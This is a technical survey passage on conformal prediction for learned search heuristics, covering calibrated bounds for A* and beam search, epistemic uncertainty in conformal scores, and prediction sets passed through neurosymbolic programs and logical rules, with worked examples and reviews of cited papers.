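At γ = 0.1, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. For two identical-looking states with costs of 18 and 22, the best prediction is exactly 18, whereas Sahay's weighted squared loss gave 18.04. A network can still learn its quantiles badly, so the program calibrates them with the score t(x) − y. For a two-sided interval, it trains two quantiles, t₁ and t₂, uses the larger of t₁(x) − y and y − t₂(x) as the score, and moves both ends outward by q.

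An engineer who already has an ensemble or a network with dropout can divide each overestimate by the standard deviation σ(x) of the predictions. The lower bound is then h(x) − qσ(x). Calibration corrects any error in scale that is the same for all states. In the earlier example, raising the dropout rate from 10% to 20% multiplied every standard deviation by 1.5. Calibration would divide q by 1.5, so the bounds would not change. It cannot correct standard deviations that are too small for some states and too large for others. Angelopoulos and Bates generally prefer quantile regression, partly because a standard deviation need not be proportional to the quantile that the bound requires.

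This kind of margin lowers uncertain estimates more than others, which changes the order in which A* expands states. A* may therefore expand fewer states than it would with a constant margin that has the same coverage, but only if σ(x) is larger where the overestimates are larger.

### A Bayesian posterior as the score

The score can also come from a full predictive distribution. Angelopoulos and Bates use the negative of its density, so the set contains every answer whose density is above a calibrated threshold. If the Bayesian model is correct and certain other technical assumptions hold, no conformal method with the same coverage produces smaller sets on average.

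A* needs only a lower bound, so cumulative probabilities are more convenient. For each of the 99 calibration states, the program computes the model's predicted probability that the cost is at most the true cost. If the tenth smallest of these probabilities is 0.02, the bound that holds with 90% probability is the model's 2% quantile rather than its 10% quantile. For the five networks with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2.55, this lowers the bound from 16.7 to 14.8. The same procedure would turn Marom and Rosman's α into a probability that holds for a single new state, which their experiments did not establish.

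Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, use full conformal prediction, which doesn't require setting examples aside. For each possible answer, this method adds the new input and that answer to the training data, refits the model, and excludes the answer if it fits too badly compared with the other examples. Fong and Holmes avoid refitting by reweighting existing posterior samples according to the probability each assigns to the added answer. A guide's training data, however, often come from earlier searches and are not exchangeable with new states. Split conformal prediction is safer in that case because only the calibration set has to be exchangeable with the new states.

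### What each guarantee depends on

The Bayesian guarantee requires the prior and likelihood to be right, while the conformal one requires exchangeability. When the average cost of the puzzles in the Gaussian example fell to 16 but the prior stayed at 20, the Bayesian bound held for only 45% of them. Calibrating on a large sample of the new puzzles would raise the margin from 1.8 to 3.8 and restore 90% coverage. Calibrating on the old puzzles would not help, because they are not exchangeable with the new ones. Fong and Holmes suggest using the difference between the two intervals as an informal check on the model, and a margin that more than doubles would be a clear warning.

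Exchangeability is usually easier to arrange than a correct Bayesian model, because an engineer can draw calibration and test problems from the same source but cannot easily verify a prior over millions of weights. If the Bayesian model is correct, though, its intervals hold for each state given the data, even for states that the search selects because their estimates are low. The conformal guarantee covers only one fresh state drawn in the same way as the calibration states, not the many related states that a search selects. Setting a conformal threshold on a Bayesian score keeps the conformal guarantee even if the model is wrong, and gives tighter bounds if the model is good.

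### What the size of a set measures

With a single margin q, the interval from h(x) − q to h(x) + q has the same width for every state x. Engineers often treat a large conformal set as a sign that the network is uncertain, but they cannot use this width to identify which states it is uncertain about. The width does reflect the network's typical error, because a badly trained network gets a larger q.

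When the answer is one of several options, such as which tactic to apply, prediction sets vary in size. Theory relates this size mainly to aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) notes that if the true probabilities are known, the entropy of the answer given the input bounds the average size of the best possible set. Zhang and Bates (2026) show in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* that when a model receives more information, the reduction in set size measures how much that information helps, up to model and calibration errors. This measure could help an engineer choose a guide's inputs, but it does not identify states for which the guide lacks training data.

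A conformal set can reflect only the uncertainty that its score captures. Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* that an ordinary classifier, which outputs one probability per answer, cannot express epistemic uncertainty. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) likewise expects its set sizes to reflect mainly aleatoric uncertainty, but notes that nobody has formalised the connection. Averaging an ensemble's outputs does not fix this, because the conformal set is then the same whether all members give a half-finished proof a 0.5 chance of success or are evenly split between 0 and 1.

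Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, instead interpret conformal results as total uncertainty, which combines variation in the answers, model error and the limited size of the calibration set. They find set size too coarse a measure of this uncertainty, so for each possible answer they use the share of scores, including the answer's own, that are at least as high as the answer's. For example, two states can have the same one-tactic set even though the second-best tactic's share is 0.09 in one and 0.01 in the other. In their classification experiments, these shares often ranked inputs by uncertainty better than set size did. However, they proved that for common regression methods the same approach gives every input the same uncertainty, even when interval widths differ.

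One solution is to put epistemic uncertainty into the score. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called EPICSCORE. The method splits the calibration set in two and uses one part to train a Bayesian model that predicts the distribution of the original score for each input. The new score is the predicted probability of an original score no higher than the one observed, and the other part of the calibration set is used to set the threshold. Suppose the model predicts normally distributed overestimates with a mean of 0 everywhere, and a standard deviation of 1 move where data are plentiful and 3 where they are scarce. A threshold of 0.92 then gives margins of 1.4 and 4.2 moves.

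EPICSCORE keeps the usual marginal coverage, and in a regression example its intervals widened in a region with almost no training data, where standard ones stayed narrow. But the theorem does not show that they widened by the right amount. If the calibration set has no examples from such a region either, the extra width depends on the Bayesian model's assumptions. Dividing the calibration set also makes coverage more variable. With 49 of the 99 states left for the threshold, the standard deviation of coverage rises from 0.030 to 0.042.

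Javanmardi and colleagues start from a set of plausible probability distributions, such as the outputs of an ensemble and all their mixtures. If every distribution in the set gives option C a probability of at most 0.1, then A and B together have at least 90% coverage for that input, provided the true distribution is in the set. This assumption allows conditional coverage despite the impossibility result. When they cannot make it, they calibrate on examples with known answer probabilities instead of single answers. For a process reward model, sampling many completions of each half-finished solution would approximate these probabilities.

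In October 2026, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, found a more direct connection to epistemic uncertainty in the difference in size between full and split conformal sets. Full conformal prediction adds each candidate answer c to the data before testing it. Let p̄ be the average probability that the posterior gives to c, and let Φ be the increase in this average after c is added. They call Φ the formability and prove that

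Var_w[p(c | x, w)] = p̄ · Φ.

The left side is the epistemic variance. By Bayes' rule, adding c multiplies the posterior weight of each setting w by p(c | x, w)/p̄. The new average is therefore the mean of p(c | x, w)² divided by p̄, and subtracting p̄ gives the variance divided by p̄. For the half-finished proof on which the members disagree completely, adding "success" raises the average from 0.5 to 1, so Φ is 0.5 and the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If every member predicts 0.5, adding "success" leaves the average unchanged, and the variance is zero.

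Formability tends to make full conformal sets larger, since training the program on a wrong answer also raises that answer's probability. Training on the calibration examples usually improves the model, which makes the sets smaller. In experiments on images and on a network of research papers, full sets were larger than split sets when calibration data were scarce and became smaller as data increased. These results contradict the usual advice to use full conformal prediction when labels are scarce.

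The difference in set size is a poor measure of uncertainty, according to Zargarbashi and colleagues, because it reduces each answer's probability to a yes or no. Estimating the variance from p̄ · Φ worked better, and in many of their image and graph benchmarks it detected errors about as well as the best existing methods. But this estimate requires refitting the model for every candidate answer, which would take far too long at each of 10,000 search nodes. A search that already uses an ensemble can compute the variance directly from the members' predictions and use it in the conformal score.

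## Keeping the guarantee over a whole search

A conformal margin set on 99 random states gives a valid bound for one more random state. A search evaluates thousands of states in the same tree and doesn't pick them at random, so a margin that is correct for single states can still fail in most searches. The main remedy is to calibrate on whole problems rather than on single states.

### How small error rates add up

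Suppose a beam search compares 32 candidate steps and lowers each score by a conformal margin, so that a score exceeds the step's true value only 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 32 scores is too high is 1 − 0.95^32, or about 81%. Errors also accumulate along a path. If the search prunes twenty times, and each pruning keeps the correct branch with probability 95%, independently of the others, the branch remains after all twenty only 36% of the time.

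Errors within one tree are rarely independent, partly because all the bounds use the same calibration set. A union bound works under any dependence because it adds up the error rates. To keep the total at 5% over twenty steps, each step can have a miss rate of only 0.25%. A finite conformal threshold at that level needs at least 399 calibration examples. With exactly 399, the threshold is the largest score among them, so a single odd example can determine it. Covering 10,000 search nodes would take 199,999 examples.

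Even the union bound requires each new state to be exchangeable with the calibration examples for its step. This condition fails when the guide influences which states the search reaches.

### The search chooses its own states

Suppose all 32 candidates have a true value of 0.5, and their scores have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score then averages about 0.71. Subtracting 0.16 from each score gives a lower bound that holds for 95% of candidates, but it holds for the highest-scoring candidate only 19% of the time, because it fails for that candidate whenever it fails for any of them. A* favors underestimates instead, because it expands states with low f first.

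Yu and colleagues examined how well a scorer selects among up to 256 candidates for the first step of a solution. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had at least one viable candidate, but the scorer's success rate at selecting one rose only slightly, leveled off or fell. A large gap between the scorer and perfect selection remained even when the search kept 16 candidates. Picking the highest of many scores probably contributed to these results, although a scorer that consistently overrates a certain kind of mistake would produce a similar pattern.

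How often a network overestimates also depends on how the test states are drawn. Sahay trained an ordinary network on a 3×3 version of Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a cell switches that cell and its neighbors on or off. The network overestimated none of the test states, which came from random scrambles, but 13.5% of the puzzle's 512 possible states. The gap is surprisingly large for such a small puzzle, and differences between training runs may explain part of it.

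A similar problem arises in protein design. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) consider a model that learns from measured proteins and then helps propose new ones with better predicted properties. The relation between inputs and answers stays the same, but the data determine which inputs come next, a change they call feedback covariate shift. In standard covariate shift, the new inputs also follow a different distribution, but one that does not depend on the data (*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, 2024). A* with conformally lowered estimates is a case of feedback, because the calibration states determine the margin and the margin affects which states A* expands.

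Fannjiang and colleagues restore coverage by weighting each example by

v(x) = p̃(x) / p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of input x in the original data and p̃(x) is its probability among the inputs the model selects. If a search reaches a certain kind of state ten times as often as the calibration sample includes it, each such state in the sample counts ten times as much. But p̃ is seldom available for a search, since it depends on every comparison made on the way to a state. The weights also cannot correct for states that never occur in the calibration distribution. Even with the right weights, the bound covers one selected state rather than every state on a path.

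Retraining the guide changes the distribution again. A theorem prover that learns from its own proofs visits different states after each round and makes different errors on them, so the guarantee no longer holds for the old margin.

### One score per problem

The problems usually come from outside the search, so the guide cannot influence them. If the calibration problems and a new problem are exchangeable, and a fixed program computes one score for each whole problem, then the scores are exchangeable too, no matter how strongly the states within a problem depend on one another. Some robot planners use this idea to calibrate whole plans.

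Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Path Reasoning*, apply it to knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. Answering "Where did the director of *Inception* study?" takes two hops, from the film to Christopher Nolan and from Nolan to University College London. An earlier method, UaG, sets a conformal threshold at each hop. If the first threshold removes Nolan, the second hop cannot recover the answer. The thresholds also break exchangeability, because they depend on the whole calibration set and determine which entities each question can reach. Swapping the new question with a calibration question could therefore change every question's scores at the second hop.

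Lin and colleagues instead run the same search on every calibration question. A network scores each path, with lower scores for more reliable paths. The question's score is the lowest score of any path that ends at a correct answer, or infinity if the search finds no such path. For a new question, the program returns the answers from all paths that score at or below the conformal threshold.

On the WebQSP benchmark, with a target coverage of 70%, the new method's answer sets included a correct answer for 76.8% of questions and contained 17.8 answers on average. UaG's sets included one for 72.3% of questions and averaged 98.8 answers. On ComplexWebQuestions, which requires longer chains of facts, UaG missed every target of 50% or more, while the new method met all of its targets up to 70%, the highest tested. Calibration by hop cannot be the only reason for the failures, because two conformal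 methods for language models that do not set thresholds by hop missed even more targets.

The new method's coverage was also suspiciously high, at 50.8% of WebQSP questions against a target of 20%. With 283 calibration questions, coverage should have been within a few points of the target if the scores were exchangeable and had no ties. The calibration questions came from the benchmark's training data, so they may have been harder for the method than the test questions. Coverage above the target is safe, but calibration questions that were easier than the test questions would have made it too low.

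Calibration also cannot recover paths that the search never finds. If the search finds no correct path for 15% of questions, no threshold can give 90% coverage. The paper's theorem does not account for this case. Even with an infinite threshold, the program returns only what it found, which doesn't include a correct answer for those questions.

### Deriving a guarantee for A*

For A*, one score per problem is enough to guarantee an optimal path with a chosen probability. The following derivation combines the conformal theorem with a known property of A*. It assumes that the guide h is fixed in advance and that all moves have positive costs.

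1. Draw n problems from the same source as future problems, and solve each one optimally.
2. For each problem, fix one optimal path, such as the first one that the exact solver finds.
3. At every state s between the start and the goal on that path, compute the overestimate h(s) − h*(s), where h*(s) is the cost of the rest of the path. The largest of these is the problem's score.
4. Let q be the conformal quantile of these n scores, which is the usual split conformal threshold for an error rate of α.
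5. On a new problem, run A* with the estimate max(0, h(s) − q), and set the estimate to 0 at every goal state.

The new problem also has a still unknown optimal path that the exact solver would have found first. By exchangeability, the largest overestimate on this path is at most q with probability at least 1 − α. If it is, the adjusted heuristic never overestimates on the path. Raising negative estimates to zero cannot cause an overestimate because true costs are never negative.

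The heuristic may still overestimate elsewhere, but this does not matter. Karpas and Domshlak (2012), in *Optimal Search with Inadmissible Heuristics*, call a heuristic globally admissible if every solvable problem has at least one optimal path along which it never overestimates. They point out that the standard proof for A* needs nothing more. Let C* be the optimal cost. Until A* expands a goal, its list contains some state s on the protected path that it has reached by a cheapest route, at cost g*(s). For this state,

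f(s) ≤ g*(s) + h*(s) = C*.

A goal reached at a higher cost has an f above C*, so A* expands s first. The first goal it expands therefore has cost C*, and

P(A* returns an optimal path) ≥ 1 − α.

This proof requires that A* can reopen states, because A* may first reach s by one route and later find another with a lower cost. *Sample Complexity of Learning Heuristic Functions for Greedy-Best-First and A\* Search* notes that A* can do without reopening if the heuristic is consistent, meaning that the estimate never falls by more than the cost of a move. Subtracting the same q everywhere does not make an inconsistent heuristic consistent, because it leaves the differences between neighboring states unchanged. In practice, reopening may take little extra time. In Sahay's puzzle experiments, A* reopened 0.0 states on average, even though the heuristics were not guaranteed to be consistent. IDA*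 needs no reopening because it keeps no list of expanded states.

The search's choice of states can no longer undermine the guarantee, because the problem and the exact solver determine the path it covers. The score also accounts for dependence between states. If overestimates have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 moves, and each path has 20 states, a 90% guarantee needs a margin of 2.6 moves when the overestimates along a path are all equal and 5.1 when they are independent. With enough calibration problems, the program finds a suitable margin without an estimate of the correlation. Marom and Rosman's power bound, by contrast, assumes that the errors are independent.

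### What the guarantee costs

The engineer needs only 19 optimally solved problems for a finite margin at the 95% level, and each solution gives the true cost of every state on its path. But the problems must be as hard as those the search will later be run on. On the 24-puzzle, exact search with pattern databases would generate more than 6 trillion nodes to solve 99 calibration problems.

If the exact solver runs out of time on a problem, the engineer can keep it and give it an infinite score. This can only raise q, so the guarantee still holds. With 99 problems and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score, so it stays finite with up to nine unsolved problems.

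Subtracting a margin also weakens the heuristic. With a margin of 5, every estimate of 5 or less becomes zero and every other estimate falls by 5, so A* usually has to expand more states. The slowdown depends on the size of the network's worst overestimates. Sahay's offset raised the average number of expansions on the 8-puzzle only from 17.3 to 17.7, but that network was already trained to give low estimates. If an admissible heuristic is available, the program can use it in place of zero as the minimum estimate, as Sahay does with the Manhattan distance.

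Subtracting less than q gives a weaker guarantee but a faster search. If q is 5 and the program subtracts 3, Futuhi and Sturtevant's bound on the excess cost implies that the path is at most 2 moves too long with probability at least 1 − α. In a sliding-tile puzzle, where the excess is always even, subtracting more than 3 is enough to guarantee an optimal path with the same probability.

Another way to lower the margin is to consider several optimal paths for each problem and use the one with the smallest worst overestimate, since A* needs only one optimal path without overestimates. However, relying on one path can slow the search. Karpas and Domshlak tested two heuristics that could overestimate away from optimal paths. The one that avoided overestimates on all optimal plans solved 547 planning problems, the one that avoided them on only a single optimal plan solved 514, and an ordinary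 admissible heuristic solved 531. According to Karpas and Domshlak, the single-plan heuristic did worst because the search had discarded other optimal plans and so took longer to find a solution.

The probability of 1 − α is an average over problems, and the failures may be concentrated among the hardest ones. After retraining the guide, the engineer can reuse the solved problems by recomputing their scores with the new guide, as long as it was not trained on them.

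### Conformal beam search

Beam search deletes branches for good, so a guarantee has to ensure that the correct branch survives every cut. Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez (2023), in *Conformal Autoregressive Generation*, developed two methods for models that write an answer one token at a time. (A token is a short piece of text.)

Their first method keeps the ordinary fixed-width beam. It uses the calibration examples whose correct sequence is in the final beam to set a conformal threshold, then returns only the sequences in a new beam that score above it. The guaranteed coverage is

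(1 − α) × b,

where b is a lower confidence limit on how often the beam contains the correct sequence. The guarantee can therefore never exceed the beam's own success rate, and an engineer learns that rate only after running the beam search on the calibration data.

The second method lets the width vary. The program first ranks the correct calibration sequences by the score of their first token, sets the threshold at a low-ranking score, and drops the sequences up to that rank from the calibration set. It repeats this with the first two tokens of the remaining sequences, then the first three, and so on. During the search, it keeps every partial sequence that meets the threshold for its length. If each threshold drops at most a share α of the remaining calibration sequences, the correct sequence remains in the search after L steps with probability at least (1 − α)^L.

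This calibration also proceeds step by step, but it avoids the problem with hop-level thresholds. The score of a correct partial sequence depends only on its own problem and the model, not on which other sequences survived. Each threshold comes from calibration sequences that passed all the earlier thresholds, as the new sequence must have done.

Deutschmann and colleagues tested both methods on adding whole numbers, with sequences of up to 5 tokens, and on predicting the products of chemical reactions, with sequences of up to 50 tokens. Ordinary beam search with a beam width of five found the right answer for 96.1% of the additions and 64.1% of the reactions.

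| Task | Method | Guaranteed coverage | Measured coverage | Sequences returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additions | Beam of 5, 95% threshold | 91.1% | 91.3% | at most 5 |
| | Beam of 5, 99% threshold | 94.8% | 95.2% | at most 5 |
| | Adaptive, 95% per step | 77.4% | 82.3% | 1.8 on average |
| | Adaptive, 98% per step | 90.4% | 92.4% | 4.8 on average |
| | Adaptive, 99% per step | 95.1% | 96.1% | 10.4 on average |
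| Reactions | Beam of 5, 95% threshold | 60.2% | 60.8% | at most 5 |
| | Beam of 5, 99% threshold | 62.5% | 63.4% | at most 5 |
| | Adaptive, 99% per step | 60.5% | 69.3% | 4.1 on average |
| | Adaptive, 99.5% per step | 77.8% | 80.6% | 47 on average |

The guarantees held on average in every setting. The adaptive method exceeded its guarantee by a wider margin, probably because many answers end before the maximum length and so go through fewer cuts. Compared with an ordinary fixed beam, it returned fewer sequences on reactions but more on additions. On reactions, it reached 69.3% coverage with an average of 4.1 sequences, while an ordinary beam needed ten to reach 69.9%. On additions, it returned 10.4 sequences on average to reach 96.1% coverage, which an ordinary beam reached with five. At the stricter setting for reactions, many beams grew to more than 100 sequences. Coverage for additions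 also varied considerably with the length of the answer.

Both tasks have a single correct sequence, but a theorem usually has many proofs, and the guarantee would cover only the one recorded in the calibration data. The prover might find a different proof, so its true success rate could be higher than the guaranteed rate.

### How length weakens the guarantee

With 99% coverage per step, the adaptive method guarantees 95% coverage over 5 steps, 60.5% over 50 and 0.004% over 1,000. A thousand steps is a modest length for a language model's reasoning. Guaranteeing 90% coverage over that length would require a miss rate of about 0.01% per step and roughly 9,500 calibration sequences.

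This exponential decline comes from using the same error rate at every step. The exact guarantee of the adaptive method is

1 − (k₁ + k₂ + … + k_L) / (N + 1),

where N is the initial number of calibration sequences and k_l is the number that the program drops at step l. An engineer can therefore fix the total in advance. With 999 calibration sequences and a total of 100, the guarantee is 90% whether the program drops 20 at each of 5 steps or 2 at each of 50. *COINS* (2026) proves a similar result for predictions made in stages. If a procedure treats all observations alike and never excludes more than c of the n + 1 observations over all stages, the true answer survives every stage with probability at least 1 − c/(n + 1). The remaining cost of length is a wider beam. Spreading the same total over more steps makes each threshold looser, so more wrong sequences survive. Over 1,000 steps, a total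 of 100 would let the program set a threshold at no more than 100 of them.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *COVER*, also try to avoid the exponential decline. Their method, CoVeR, groups tokens with similar score distributions and gives each group its own threshold at each step, so that the search does not routinely discard correct sequences containing rare tokens. It chooses the thresholds jointly so that at least a fraction 1 − α of the complete calibration sequences survive. The paper reports no experiments, so its coverage cannot be compared with Deutschmann and colleagues' results.

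Chen and colleagues' bound on CoVeR's failure rate grows with the number of steps, because it is α plus error terms for every group at every step. With 10,000 calibration sequences, one group per step, α = 0.1 spread evenly over the steps and 90% confidence, the bound is about 0.31 for 50 steps and 0.86 for 200. More groups would make it larger. The error terms shrink as calibration data increase, so their claim that coverage does not depend on length is correct only in the limit of unlimited data.

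The proof also has a gap. It applies an inequality that requires thresholds to be fixed in advance, but CoVeR chooses its thresholds using the same calibration data. Keeping some of the data for a separate test would fix this.

Calibrating one score per problem would give a simpler guarantee. Suppose an engineer has set thresholds Q_l by any method, including CoVeR's, and has a fresh set of calibration problems. If σ_l is the score of the first l tokens of a problem's correct sequence, the problem's score is

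r = max over l of (Q_l − σ_l),

which is the furthest the correct sequence ever falls below a threshold. The engineer takes the conformal quantile q of these scores and lowers every threshold by q. The correct sequence for a new exchangeable problem then survives all the cuts with probability at least 1 − α, whatever its length, provided that the program has enough memory to keep every sequence that passes. At α = 0.1, nine problems are enough for a finite q, but longer sequences have more chances to fall far below a threshold, so q tends to grow with length and the beam becomes wider.

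## Passing prediction sets through programs and logical rules

A guarantee for A* or beam search is little help if the search's inputs are wrong. In an earlier example, a network misread a cost of 3 as an 8, and A* returned the best route for the wrong costs. If the network had returned the set {3, 8} instead, the program could have run A* once with each cost and reported that the best route goes through A if the digit is a 3 and through B if it is an 8.

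Researchers often study this problem using the task of adding two handwritten digits, where a network reads the digits and a program adds them. If the conformal set is {3, 8} for one image and {5} for the other, the program adds every combination and returns {8, 13}. When both digit sets contain the true digits, the set of sums contains the true sum. If each digit set contains the true digit with 95% probability, then by the union bound the set of sums contains the true sum with at least 90% probability. Actual coverage can be higher because errors sometimes cancel. If the digits were 4 and 4, both digit sets would be wrong, but the true sum of 8 would still be in {8, 13}.

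### Prediction sets as abstract values

Every combination from two digit sets can be tried, but the prediction set of an object detector can contain infinitely many lists of objects and positions. Ramalingam, Park and Bastani (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction*, replace such a set with an abstract value, a compact description that covers every list in the set and possibly other lists. Each detected object is described by a set of possible categories and an interval for each coordinate. They then run the program on these descriptions using abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that never leaves out a possible result.

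One program counts the people within 300 pixels of the left edge of a photograph. A detection that is certainly a person in that strip adds 1 to both ends of the interval for the count. A detection that might not be a person or might lie outside the strip adds 1 only to the upper end. One certain and two possible detections therefore give a count of 1 to 3.

These descriptions can grow quickly. As an interval, {3, 8} becomes 3 to 8, and adding 5 gives 8 to 13, six sums instead of two. If ten digits each have the set {3, 8}, only 11 sums are possible, but interval arithmetic returns all 51 whole numbers from 30 to 80. Interval arithmetic also ignores relations between values, so subtracting the interval 3 to 8 from itself gives −5 to 5, even though subtracting a digit from itself always gives 0. The digit sets must also be larger, because 90% coverage for a sum of ten digits allows each set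 a miss rate of only 1%.

Ramalingam and colleagues reduce this growth by also calibrating simple values inside the program, such as the count. In their example, the detector finds one person where there are two. Calibrating the count directly gives a margin of 1, so the count is 0 to 2. Propagation gives 1 to 3, and the intersection is 1 to 2, which includes the true count. Both intervals must contain the true count, so the permitted error is split between them.

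The disadvantage is that the engineer must know the program in advance, because a margin for the count is useful only to programs that compute that count. A detector calibrated on its own can be used in any program. Ramalingam and colleagues tested programs on handwritten digits and on photographs from MS-COCO, a standard object-detection data set, and report that the prediction sets met the coverage target and had a reasonable size.

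### Partial programs as prediction sets

A network can also write the program itself. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so even a small fraction is too many to list. *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code* (Khakhar, Mell and Bastani, 2023) represents a set of programs by one partial program with holes. The set contains every program that can be produced by filling the holes.

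In one example, a model writes a database query that joins two tables, while the correct query joins three. The method returns

SELECT COUNT(*) FROM countries AS t1 JOIN ?? on ?? WHERE t1.countryname = "usa"

The holes replace 6 of the 18 words in the model's query. A hole can hold any sequence of tokens, so the correct query fits, with its extra join entirely inside the second hole. A symbolic search filling the holes would still have to find that join, which the model left out. The guarantee therefore identifies code that the search can keep, but does not limit how much work remains.

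The algorithm starts from the model's most probable program and replaces whole branches of its syntax tree with holes. It may turn `print([1,2,3])` into `print([??])` or `print(??)`, but not into `print([??)`, where the brackets don't match. The user limits the number of holes, and Khakhar and colleagues found that a limit of one worked well in practice. An integer linear program selects the branches so that each more cautious partial program for an input removes everything the previous one did and more. A single threshold then controls how much code the algorithm removes.

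This threshold is calibrated to give a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. With confidence 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the partial programs contain the correct program for at least a fraction 1 − ε of new inputs. This protects against an unlucky calibration set, as does the stricter threshold described earlier for puzzle states.

Khakhar and colleagues tested the method on PICARD, a model that writes database queries, and on Codex, a general code model from OpenAI. The sets met the guarantee and were considerably smaller than those of a simpler baseline. A correct program counts as a miss if it differs from the reference program in the data, as with the recorded proofs in conformal beam search.

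### Filtering and conditioning on a rule

Logical rules can make a prediction set smaller by excluding impossible answers. *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) compares two ways of doing this for rules written in propositional logic. Semantic filtering computes an ordinary conformal set and then deletes the answers that break the rule. Semantic conditioning rescales the network's probabilities so that those of the valid answers add up to 1, and calibrates with the rescaled values.

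Suppose the two digits must be both odd or both even, and the network gives the pair (8, 5) a probability of 0.6, (3, 5) a probability of 0.3, and other valid pairs 0.1 in total. With a threshold of 0.2, the ordinary set contains (8, 5) and (3, 5), and filtering leaves only (3, 5). With a threshold of 0.4, the ordinary set contains only (8, 5), so filtering leaves nothing. Conditioning divides by the total probability of the valid pairs, 0.4, which raises (3, 5) to 0.75. This has the same effect as multiplying the threshold by 0.4 for this input, so conditioning is more lenient where the network gives most of its probability to impossible answers.

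Both methods keep the conformal guarantee if every true answer satisfies the rule. If 3% of true answers break the rule, filtering deletes them, and the guarantee falls from 90% to 87%. With either method, a set with threshold t has at most 1/t members, because the probabilities add up to at most 1.

Filtering takes little computation, since checking an answer takes time proportional to the length of the formula. Conditioning requires computing the total probability of all valid answers, which is intractable in general but feasible if the formula compiles into a small logical circuit. Ledaguenel and colleagues favor conditioning for networks trained with the same rescaling, because the raw probabilities of these networks are often uninformative. Their comparison is theoretical, so it doesn't show how much smaller the sets would be on real data.

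### COCOCO

A user may want a set of digits as well as a set of sums, and the two should agree. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, introduce a method for this called COCOCO. Here the digits are the concepts and the sum is the label. The method works as follows:

1. Calibrate a set of labels with miss rate α.
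2. Calibrate a set for each of the k concepts with miss rate β/k, and form all their combinations. By the union bound, this concept set has a miss rate of at most β.
3. Delete every label that no combination in the concept set produces (deduction).
4. Delete every combination whose label was not in the original label set (abduction).

Suppose the digit sets are {3, 8} and {5}, and the label set is {8, 9}. The combinations (3, 5) and (8, 5) sum to 8 and 13. Deduction deletes the label 9 and abduction deletes (8, 5), which leaves the label 8 and the combination (3, 5). Repeating the steps would change nothing. A label remains only if some combination in the concept set produces it, and abduction keeps that combination because its label was in the label set.

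If the rules are right, the correct label and combination both remain whenever the two original sets contain them. The two sets' miss rates can add up, so the guaranteed coverage is 1 − α − β. With 95% coverage for the label set and for each digit set, the guarantee is 85%. Deducing the sum from the digit sets alone would guarantee 90%, so the intersection produces smaller sets but has a lower guarantee.

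Bortolotti and colleagues tested COCOCO on eight data sets. Their main results cover four of them and use DeepProbLog, which computes a label's probability by adding up the probabilities of all concept combinations that produce it. The comparison method follows Ramalingam and colleagues and revises only the labels, so both methods return the same label sets. The table compares their concept sets. The target was 90% for each original set.

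| Data set | Possible combinations | Concept set size, labels revised | Concept set size, COCOCO | Concept coverage, labels revised | Concept coverage, COCOCO | Label coverage, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 16 | 5.3 | 2.9 | 91% | 83% | 88% |
| RIVAL-10 images | 128 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 92% | 84% | 89% |
| Restaurant reviews | 1,024 | 75.1 | 53.5 | 90% | 83% | 87% |
| Even and odd digit sums | 100 | 100 | 12.1 | 100% | 90% | 90% |

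COCOCO's concept sets are smaller, but they contain the right combination less often. Lowering the target for the ordinary concept sets to about 83% would shrink them too, and the paper's main comparison doesn't show how much of the difference would remain. COCOCO's clearer benefit is that all of its concept combinations agreed with the label set on every data set, while the comparison method's share ranged from about 8% to 94%. The extra computation is modest, with running time at most 1.5 times that of the original systems, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

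For the digit sums, nearly all the reduction comes from arithmetic. The original concept set contained all 100 pairs of digits, so the network had not eliminated any. The label sets contained 1.55 sums on average, and each sum in this data set (6, 10 or 12) can come from seven to nine pairs, with an average of eight. Listing the pairs for 1.55 sums would therefore give about 12.4 pairs, close to COCOCO's 12.1.

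The guarantee is weaker if the rules are incomplete or wrong. Let δ be the probability that deduction yields the correct label when the concept set is right. The guaranteed label coverage is then

(1 − β)δ − α.

In the RIVAL-10 experiment, seven attributes such as wheels and wings describe ten classes, but cars and trucks have the same attributes, and so do dogs and horses. Bortolotti and colleagues give δ as 0.8, because deduction misses two of the ten classes if it returns only one from each pair. With α = β = 0.1, the guarantee is 62%, compared with 90% for a label set built without the rules.

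The measured label coverage of 89% is well above this guarantee, but too high to be consistent with δ = 0.8. The concept sets were right for 92% of images. Even if deduction found the correct label for the other 8%, coverage could be at most 0.92 × 0.8 + 0.08, or about 82%. The program probably kept both classes when two were tied. If so, the experiment did not really test rules that lose correct labels.

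A variant lets the user limit the average set size instead of setting an error rate. For each concept, it divides a candidate's score by the average score over the calibration examples and the candidate. For the true value, this ratio, called an e-value, has an expected value of at most 1, so it reaches 1/β with probability at most β. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, so the concepts don't need separate error rates, but the number of concepts still affects the size of the sets. With four concepts and β = 0.1, the four ratios can add up to nearly 40, so a combination can remain in the set even if one concept's score is almost 40 times the average. A separate e-value set for that concept with miss rate β/4 would have the same limit.

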